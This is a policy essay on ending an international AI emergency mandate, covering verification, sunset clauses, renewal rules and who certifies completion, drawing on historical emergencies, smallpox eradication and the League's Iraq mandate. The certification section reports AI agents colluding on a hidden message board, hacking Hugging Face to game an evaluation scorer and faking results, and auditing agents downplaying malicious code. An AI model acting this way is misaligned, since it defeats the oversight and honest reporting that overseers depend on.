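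Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a swab, but a finished training run leaves no such residue in the building. An AI inspectorate would therefore also have to compare chip registers with factory output, electricity and cooling records, purchases, researchers' movements and intelligence from member states. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to this kind of cross-checking between state reports, inspectors' findings and other sources.

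Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools. Krawec rates an AI version of the agency's open-source database, which gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements, as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent. Compulsory hardware inventories get a low feasibility rating because they require a central body with the power to demand them. Without inventories, researchers who spot an unfamiliar data centre have no official list to compare it with.

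### How ready the methods are

Engineers have made the most progress on verifying declared sites. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Recording traffic inside the data centre is harder. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware for Plan A's whole system at single-digit billions of dollars. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* judged that current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running. This would help with the alignment certificates discussed earlier, since inspectors could check that the model in use is the one testers examined.

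Few of these methods have been used at full scale or against a determined opponent. Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot that reruns calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used electrical measurements from an H200, including cases where training was hidden inside work declared as inference. But software that classifies workloads has not been systematically tested against operators who try to disguise training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

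Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for whitesites to be ready in one or two years. Scher and colleagues think on-chip security features that could withstand a capable state will likely take two to five years, plus time to install them. Neither technology solves the problem of undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre, explicitly excludes undeclared computing power. Inspectors could plausibly be ready to check declared data centres before the end of the decade, if governments paid for the work. Confidence about hidden ones would still depend mostly on spies, sales records and informants.

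### One central authority in place of another

Critics can object that ending a mandate this way only replaces a body that controls AI with a permanent one that controls chips. The usual reply is that a monitor has narrower powers than a developer. It can stop others from building a superintelligence but does not own one. Corrupt inspectors could steal secrets or overlook a violation, but a corrupt project with the only AGI might be able to take over a country.

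The reply is right about a body that only observes and reports, but MIRI's technical body would do much more. It could refuse training runs, decide which techniques developers may use, approve every transfer of chips and demand copies of the models trained under its supervision. Its director-general could change the computation limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. Once an economy depends on AI, whoever can disable its chips can do enormous damage to it.

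Scher and colleagues answer the worry about authoritarianism by pointing to the alternative, a race that might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument against the race, but it doesn't show that a monitor needs all these powers.

Verification can work without a central inspectorate. Under the American–Soviet missile treaties, the two sides inspected each other, and in Plan A each country regulates its own companies while the others check. This avoids creating a global regulator, but smaller countries would have to rely heavily on the superpowers' findings. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that monitoring may reveal a violation but cannot give a state a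 reason to stay in the agreement.

Some central power would probably remain, but a mandate could limit it. The mandate could let inspectors examine models on site but not copy them, and require several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. It could also give every member the inspectors' full evidence, which MIRI's draft guarantees only to the United States and China.

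## Should the mandate simply expire on a set date?

Ending a mandate on the basis of verified alignment, defensive stability or a verification regime requires someone to judge whether the danger has fallen, and people can dispute or delay that judgement. If the mandate instead lapses on 1 January 2032 unless its members renew it, nobody has to decide this, and everyone will know on 2 January whether it is still in force. A set date also puts the burden on those who want to extend the mandate, because it ends if nobody acts. Governments that would never give up authority over AI indefinitely might do so for five years. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out who may declare an emergency and how, but include too little about how it ends. A sunset clause, as this kind of expiry date is known, is the simplest remedy.

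The main objection is that a set date is unrelated to the danger. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, could be extended by at most five years. The two governments used that extension, and the treaty has now expired, as Finke notes, but the weapons are as destructive as before.

People can also prepare for a known expiry date, a risk that Finke raises about AI developers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and let any party end it, with two years' notice, at the close of 1936 or later. Japan gave notice in December 1934. While the limits still applied, its navy began designing the Yamato class, nearly twice the permitted size, and it laid down the first ship in 1937.

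A third worry is that renewal becomes a formality. The likelihood of this depends less on the length of the term than on who may renew the mandate and how much effort renewal takes.

### Four emergencies with time limits

The Roman Republic had the strictest time limit. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. According to the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004), a dictator could serve for six months at most, with no renewal. Romans named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed or appointed another dictator to succeed him. It also helped that a consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to want a dictator, and that the dictator depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war.

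The office then fell out of use for 120 years. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, just after taking Rome with his own army, under a new law that made him dictator with no time limit. He later resigned. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, received a ten-year term in 46 BC and became dictator for life in early 44 BC, shortly before his assassination. Neither man had to break the six-month rule, since each could get a law that set it aside. The limit had worked while dictators depended on other people for soldiers and money. A project with the only AGI might depend on nobody, which would put it closer to Sulla's position.

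The United States sets a time limit on national emergencies, but the president can easily extend it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after finding that four old emergencies, the earliest from 1933, were still in force. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice stopping a determined president takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress did end the covid-19 emergency in 2023, but Joe Biden signed the resolution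 and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

The oldest emergency still in force under the Act was declared on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have continued the emergency every year since, most recently in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of about 200 words. It gives two reasons for renewal, that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still implementing the agreements of January 1981. The first could justify renewal for as long as relations remain poor. The second is stronger, because a legal settlement now depends on the emergency powers and ending them could disturb it. An AI mandate could easily become hard to end for the same reason if it were the only legal basis for inspectors' access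 to data centres, which ought to be permanent.

The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* argues that Congress plays far too weak a role in this system. The Cato Institute would reverse the default, so that new emergencies would expire within about 20 days, or 90 days under the sanctions law used against Iran, unless Congress approved them. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal. This would be an improvement, but legislatures can also renew out of habit. Ackerman notes that Israel has been under a state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but parliament can renew it any number of times by a simple majority.

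France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, under a law that required parliament's consent to extend it beyond twelve days. Parliament extended it six times, by between two and seven months each time. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament added six months. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but only after a new law had made versions of several of its powers part of ordinary law. Prefects, the state's local representatives, could still set up security zones and close places of worship, and the interior minister could still restrict suspects' movements. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

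Some of this was defensible, since the new law required a judge's approval for house searches, which the emergency had not. But anyone who counted only emergencies would record a success in 2017, even though a person the police suspected might have noticed little difference. If the drafters of an AI mandate leave useful powers in the emergency law, they give people a reason to renew it, but if they move those powers into ordinary law, the powers may never end.

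The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews its polio emergency much more often. It declared the emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked its expert committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026) reports that the emergency remained in place after the committee's 44th meeting, in January 2026. The committee met again in May and held its 46th meeting on 30 September. The emergency was still in force that November, more than twelve years after it was declared.

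The regulations behind the polio emergency set a stricter limit. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, that limit was reached in May 2015. Targets have slipped as well. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) mentions a goal of eradicating wild poliovirus and stopping outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived strain by the end of 2023.

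These reviews are meaningful, because polio is still spreading and the committee does change its findings. *Polio*, a page from the British travel-health service TravelHealthPro, lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed at the September meeting. The committee has criteria for deciding that a country is no longer infected, after which it monitors the country for another 12 months. So frequent review has worked fairly well for individual countries without ending the whole emergency. The emergency also consists mostly of advice about vaccination and travel, so prolonging it does much less harm than prolonging a monopoly on AI would.

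| Case | Length of a term | Who could renew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Six months | Nobody | About ninety dictators kept to the limit; later laws removed it for Sulla and Caesar |
| US emergency over Iran | One year | The president | Renewed every year since 1979 |
| French state of emergency | Twelve days, then two to seven months | Parliament | Ended after almost two years; several powers became permanent |
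| WHO polio emergency | About three months | The director-general, advised by experts | Still in force after 46 meetings |

In all four cases, the power was supposed to lapse unless someone renewed it. The deadline did little to restrain an official who could renew the power alone, because that took only a signed notice. An AI agency that could extend its own mandate would probably do so every time.

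### Making each renewal harder

Ackerman proposed making renewals progressively harder to win, a scheme he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". His emergency constitution, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, would let a government act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting and two at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the legislature, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. The 60% threshold has a precedent in South Africa's constitution, which requires the same share to sustain an emergency.

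Ackerman expects the rising threshold to change behaviour well before it blocks a renewal. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who voted for the emergency at first can later refuse to extend it, saying they have already supported it twice. To stop the government from hiding its mistakes, opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. After an emergency lapsed, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall in steps on the same timetable, so a government could not immediately declare another with 51%.

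France's votes to extend its state of emergency give a rough idea of how this might work. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the second, in February 2016, by 212 to 31, both far above Ackerman's thresholds. In May, only 66 of its 577 members voted for or against the third, which passed by 46 to 20. That is 69.7%, just short of the 70% his scale would have required at about that point. Under his scale, the emergency would then have lapsed seven weeks before the Nice attack, which happened even though the emergency was still in force. After the attack, the Assembly voted 489 to 26 to continue, enough to meet any of the thresholds. The government would surely have brought more of its members to the chamber in May if it had needed them. Still, the votes suggest that an escalator can block a renewal that few people care about, but not one that follows a fresh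 shock.

David Cole, reviewing Ackerman's later book in The New York Review of Books in 2006, pointed out that an ordinary law like the escalator cannot bind a later Congress. If 21% of senators blocked an extension, a simple majority could, with the president's approval, repeal the escalator or pass the same powers in another law. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent this, and Ackerman accepted that one was practically impossible. *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy, because it is hard to see why politicians as prone to panic and opportunism as he thinks would adopt the restraint or respect it.

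Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that repeated votes would produce calm deliberation. Groups that mostly agree tend to move toward extreme versions of their shared view, and both repeated discussion and supermajority rules may make this worse. Undecided legislators could join the majority, which would help the government reach the higher vote thresholds. They add that several months of emergency is not a short time, but that emergency power is also "short when it needs to be long", because much useful work against terrorism is slow and undramatic.

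Cole's objection has less force against a treaty, because one country's legislature cannot rewrite it for everyone. But an escalator would work oddly in an organisation with weighted votes. In the AGI project that Forethought proposes, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15% between them. If votes followed equity exactly, the United States could win the first renewal alone. When the threshold rose to 60%, it would need another 8 points, which the other founders could supply. At 70%, even all the founders together would fall short, so they would need votes from countries outside the group. The United States could also end the mandate at any renewal by voting no. This arrangement would suit countries worried about American dominance, but not those worried about an American rush to superintelligence.

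The deeper problem is that Ackerman designed his escalator for threats that cannot destroy the state, which he distinguishes from existential ones. His emergency is meant to reassure the public without doing lasting damage to liberty. If it ends too soon and terrorists strike again, the legislature can declare another. If an AI mandate ended too soon, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake, and under the 80% rule just over a fifth of the votes could end it. Ackerman expects support to stay that high only if attackers keep striking with devastating effect, but a working mandate would prevent such strikes. An escalator that stopped at 60% would be safer for AI because it would not make the end almost automatic, and renewal would still require more than a narrow majority.

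### What Intelsat's interim terms achieved

A date can also force people to negotiate what comes next. The deadline in Forethought's draft treaty has this purpose. The treaty is modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964. The terms favored the United States, which had the rockets and most of the expertise. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), held 61% of the initial investment and votes and managed the system. Other governments accepted this partly because the agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, with the aim of bringing them into force by January 1970.

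A conference to negotiate the permanent agreements opened in Washington in February 1969. The agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force in February 1973, three years late. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so there was no gap. The United States gave up a lot under the permanent terms. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and management passed in stages from Comsat to the organisation's own staff.

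The clause worked, but the deadline alone does not explain why. Since the old terms would have continued anyway, the United States could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal. It had reason to settle because an international telephone call needs an earth station and a willing government at both ends, and Intelsat needed the traffic of its members, which had grown to more than 70. Other countries had this leverage in 1971, but they might not have it five years after AGI arrives, when the project might no longer need their money, researchers or markets. Countries that sign an interim AI treaty should therefore secure the main permanent terms at the start, while they still have chips and chip-making machines to bargain with.

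### How long a term would suit AI

No period in these cases fits AI well. Finke assumes that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, so with yearly renewals, China could catch up between votes. The five-year term Finke recommends is more than eight times as long as that lead, and the members would be choosing it with very little idea of what AI could do by the end. Anthropic's June 2026 rating of the risk from Mythos 5 lasted less than three months.

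Very short terms also cause problems. The polio committee met in May 2026, but its statement did not appear until 25 August, when the next quarterly review was already due. Some of the evidence needed for an AI mandate, such as a year of monitored use, takes longer than three months to gather. If members voted every two months, they would often have nothing new to consider, and the vote could become a formality.

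More frequent votes also create more chances for the mandate to lapse by accident. Suppose each renewal carries a 2% chance of a lapse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a boycott, a budget dispute or a change of government. Over ten years, the mandate would have about an 82% chance of avoiding such a lapse with yearly votes, but only about a 30% chance with votes every two months.

The members could instead hold a review whenever developers produced a significantly more capable model, and keep a calendar date only as an outer limit. They could also set different dates for different powers. New chip factories take years to build, so rules for counting chips could reasonably run for five years at a time. Secrecy about test results should need a fresh justification every few months, because the results go out of date quickly and extending secrecy unnecessarily hides mistakes. The monopoly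 on frontier training is the hardest power to set a term for. It does the most harm if it lasts too long, but members could not restore it once several developers had caught up, so it should never lapse just because a vote was late.

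## Who should certify that the mission is complete?

Even a mandate with an expiry date needs a certifier, because members voting on renewal will want to know whether the danger has passed. The certifier could be the project itself, its member governments, a panel of experts, a legislature, a court, or AI systems working as auditors.

| Certifier | What it can see | What it gains from each answer | Who appoints and pays it | Does its finding bind? |
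|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project | Nearly everything | "Safe" lets it release its AI; "still dangerous" preserves its monopoly | Its owners or founding governments | Only if the mandate gives it the decision |
| Member governments | The project's reports and their own intelligence | The leading state may gain from delay, and those behind it from an early end | Voters or ruling parties | Yes |
| Expert panel | Whatever the project must show it | Little directly, though members may want future access or work | Whoever the mandate names | Usually not |
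| Legislature | Testimony, and papers it can obtain | Credit for ending the emergency, or blame for ending it too soon | Voters | Yes, within one country |
| Court | Evidence that the parties present | Very little | Governments, usually with secure terms | Yes, on legal questions |
| AI auditors | More records than people could read | Unknown | Whoever trains and runs them | Not unless people adopt it |

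The certifiers that can see most also have the most at stake, while the more disinterested ones depend on other people for their evidence.

### OpenAI's AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, spent years trying to settle who should certify a milestone in AI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a press report that a 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors could receive. Accountants could check this test more easily,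 but a very popular product might pass it without being generally intelligent.

Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an October 2025 article, points out that this gave OpenAI an obvious reason to declare early and Microsoft an equally obvious reason to slow the process down.

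That month the companies changed the terms. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the declaration, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). The technology writer Siegler thought this was better than leaving a decision with "a huge conflict of interest" to the board, but he asked who would sit on the panel and how it could define something nobody else could. The panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI could have delayed a finding by not making one.

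Six months later the companies replaced the condition with a date. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, the payments run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions no panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI said the reason was greater predictability. The change is a bad sign for any treaty that would depend on the same finding, because these two companies had plenty of money, expert staff and a strong interest in getting the test right.

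In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. They didn't need to, because no money depended on the claim any longer. The expert committee in Forethought's draft treaty would have to make the same finding, and a deadline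 for the whole treaty would depend on it.

### The case for letting the project decide

There are good arguments for self-certification. The project's staff have watched the model through training and know which tests it nearly failed. Outsiders have often seen only the finished product, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only at that stage misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Staff can also act quickly. The evidence that an AI is safe would include its design and its remaining weaknesses, so showing it to outsiders would increase the risk of a leak.

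OpenAI's 2026 pause showed the advantage of speed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. An outside panel could hardly have convened in those eleven days. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The people who knew how the model had gained access were probably also the best judges of whether they had blocked that route.

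But each idle day cost OpenAI money and helped its rivals, and it alone decided when the new controls were good enough. A project with an emergency mandate would have a further conflict of interest. It would benefit most from finding that its own AI is safe and everyone else's is still dangerous, because it could then release its AI and keep its monopoly. That finding might be true, but others should be able to check it independently.

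A project should therefore be free to halt on its own authority. It should also write the first draft of any case for ending the mandate, because nobody else knows enough, but someone else should decide whether the case succeeds. Concern about secrecy is a reason to bring in a few cleared outsiders, as OpenAI did after a much more serious incident.

### What METR could see

Outside investigators can establish a lot, including things that embarrass the company hosting them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI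 had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Their investigation was still narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but could not judge whether OpenAI had made a repeat unlikely, which is closer to what a certifier would have to decide. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, or search the company's infrastructure themselves.

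They also depended on OpenAI for their data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a broader search, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but a certifier's access shouldn't depend on such generosity. METR estimates that it received a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Because more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, it could not rule out that some agents had altered their own records, though all the fakes it found were small and obvious tests.

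METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but METR reports that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Unusually, METR also admits that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt it. But any certifier that needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, and one with a legal right of entry would feel much less.

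According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo has six people there for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

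OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks it falls short of the pledge. Under the pilot's terms, Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That term is worth copying into any mandate, because it lets readers tell whether an investigator found nothing wrong or was not allowed to look.

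### AI systems as auditors

METR's team could not have read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

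The auditing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The auditing agent did not make clear in its summary that this was malicious and deceptive. A second auditing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR did not catch either auditing agent lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

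Any certifier of AGI will probably need AI auditors, because the records will keep getting longer. It could at least use models from a different developer than the AGI's, and measure how much they miss by planting disguised violations in the records. If the auditors find all of 50 planted violations, the certifier can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 6% of violations like those. The test works only if the auditors cannot recognise the planted violations and report just those. The findings should be leads for people to investigate, because a certifier that accepted an AI's report as proof that AI is safe would be assuming what it was supposed to establish.

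### Governments, legislatures and courts

Governments can enforce their findings. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again by 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. However, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of new models is formally voluntary and disclaims any power of preclearance.

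No panel could have stopped those models so quickly. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, so outsiders had no official standard for judging the decision. Anthropic may have fixed a specific fault in those nineteen days, or the two sides may simply have reached a deal. If a government ended an emergency mandate this way, other countries could not tell whether the danger had fallen or the politics had changed.

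A legislature would do this more openly, and its opposition members have a reason to ask awkward questions. It is poorly suited to judging whether a safety case is sound, because most members would rely on whichever experts their party trusts. But ending a mandate also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and elected representatives have a better claim to make that decision than technical experts do.

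Courts have occasionally ruled on whether an emergency is over. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), the US Supreme Court considered a rent-control law that Congress had justified by Washington's housing shortage after the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends, and the Court sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts. The Court was much less willing to review such questions when national security was at stake. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), a German challenged his deportation under a wartime power three years after Germany had surrendered. The Court held, by five votes to four, that ending a war is a political act and left the matter to the government. A court would probably treat an AI emergency more like the second case. It could still enforce deadlines, order the publication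 of evidence and rule on whether the certifier had followed the mandate.

### How the world certified the end of smallpox

WHO began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. In 1971, with outbreaks continuing in Africa and Asia, an expert committee decided that to succeed, a country would have to search actively for cases and find none for at least two years, apart from imported cases that were contained. The committee chose two years because experience suggested that good surveillance found any leftover outbreak within twelve months.

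Smallpox took about two and a half weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a hidden chain of infection would have had to pass through about forty people to last two years. Even if health workers had only a 10% chance of noticing each case, the chain would have had about a 1.5% chance of going unnoticed that long.

That reasoning holds only if people keep looking. After India's last smallpox case in 1975, health workers searched some 100 million households. They offered rewards for reports, sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories, and looked for pockmarks on children born after the supposed last case.

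Each country where the risk had been high prepared a file on its own campaign. An international commission then visited to check the file in the field, and it could ask for more work before signing. The first commission went to South America in 1973. WHO tried to appoint people whose doubts would be taken seriously, including experts from countries that would suffer if the finding were wrong. This was sensible, because some governments had hidden outbreaks earlier in the campaign.

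The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who developed a rash in October 1977. Commissions finished their work in the Horn of Africa two years later. A global commission, which had reviewed the evidence from every region, signed its certificate on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox on 8 May 1980.

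In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a university laboratory. The global commission took this danger into account. It recommended that countries stop routine vaccination, but that WHO hold enough vaccine for 200 million people, restrict the remaining stocks of virus and keep investigating suspected cases. Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since.

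### What carries over to AI

The committee set its standard six years before the last natural case, when nobody could know which country it would inconvenience. The drafters of an AI mandate could also set their standard early, and could derive it the way the committee arrived at two years. They could hide test clusters of chips, measure how long inspectors took to find them, and require a search at least twice that long to find nothing. The search could not go on for many years, though, because dangerous training would need steadily fewer chips.

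The biological features that made smallpox eradication verifiable are much harder to match with AI. Smallpox infected only people, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and survivors often carried scars. Once the last chain of infection had ended, the disease could return only from a laboratory. AI has no equivalent last case from which to start a waiting period, because a developer could build a dangerous system the day after certification. An AI or a government could also evade the search deliberately, which a virus cannot do. An AI might behave well until the search ended, and a government might move its chips before the inspectors arrived.

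Certifying the end of smallpox was also politically easier. Almost everyone gained from an accurate certificate, because countries could stop paying for vaccination and accepting its side effects. Nobody had to give up a source of power, except that the United States and Russia were expected to destroy their remaining stocks of the virus. They still hold them, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off their destruction. An AI project would have to hand over something far more valuable than those stocks.

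### Dividing the task

WHO's procedure worked partly because it divided responsibility. Countries supplied the evidence, visiting experts checked it, and a political assembly made the declaration. Expert bodies also reported to the League of Nations on Iraq's readiness for independence, and later to the UN Security Council on Iraq's weapons, but the League and the Council made the final decisions.

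For an AI mandate, the project would write the case for ending a stage. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would test that case, using their own AI tools and choosing their own samples. An expert panel would then publish its answers to questions fixed in advance in the mandate, along with any dissents. Member governments would vote on the finding within a set time, say sixty days, and would have to publish their reasons if they rejected it. A court could hear complaints that someone had withheld evidence or missed a deadline, but it would not decide whether the AI was safe.

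The drafters should not give every certifying body a veto. If three bodies each had an independent 90% chance of approving a justified ending, all three would approve it only 73% of the time, and five bodies would all approve it only 59% of the time. A second team of inspectors with its own data would guard against a premature ending better than a third committee reading the first team's report.

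The panel should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for the project to declare success, which the panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft apparently could not do. It should also be able to withdraw its finding if new evidence appears. Both the countries that would lose from an early ending and those that would lose from a late one should choose members. Members should be barred from working for the project for several years after they leave the panel. The governments should fund the panel for its whole term in advance, because experts who had to ask the project for next year's budget would have even more reason to be tactful than METR did.

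## What happened when the League of Nations set a test for ending Iraq's mandate?

In 1931, the League of Nations wrote a general test for ending a mandate and applied it to Iraq within months. Its experts asked many of the right questions, but they had to get nearly all the answers from Britain, which held the mandate and had already decided to end it.

After the First World War, the victorious powers took over Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. They held these territories as mandates under the League's supervision instead of annexing them. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, provisionally recognised some of the former Ottoman communities as independent nations. A "mandatory" power would advise and assist them "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The Covenant set no date for this and did not explain how to tell when a country had met the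 condition. Each mandatory power sent a yearly report to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts in Geneva. The Commission could question the power's representatives and advise the League's Council, but the Council made the decisions.

### Britain decides to leave

Britain never formally imposed a mandate on Iraq. Bentwich (1931), in *The Development of the A Mandates 1928-1930*, explains that Iraqis resisted mandate status so strongly that Britain put the main terms into a treaty with King Faisal instead. In 1927 Britain promised to propose Iraq for League membership in 1932 if the country was progressing satisfactorily. This did not satisfy Iraqi nationalists, and in 1929 Britain dropped the condition and announced that it would propose Iraq in 1932.

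In January 1930 the Council asked the Commission what general conditions a territory should meet before its mandate ended. That June, while the Commission was still working on an answer, Britain and Iraq signed a treaty of alliance for the period after the mandate.

Susan Pedersen's *Getting Out of Iraq—in 1932* (2010) describes Britain, which held the mandate, as eager to end it and the Commission, which supervised it, as reluctant. On her account, Britain wanted to leave because an alliance with a friendly Iraqi government would protect British interests more cheaply than the mandate did, and without the yearly questioning in Geneva. Some of the Commission's members came from countries with mandates of their own, where Iraq's independence would encourage similar demands. Bentwich (1933), in *The Termination of the A Mandates*, called it a "remarkable spectacle" to see Britain trying to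 persuade a sceptical commission that Iraq was ready.

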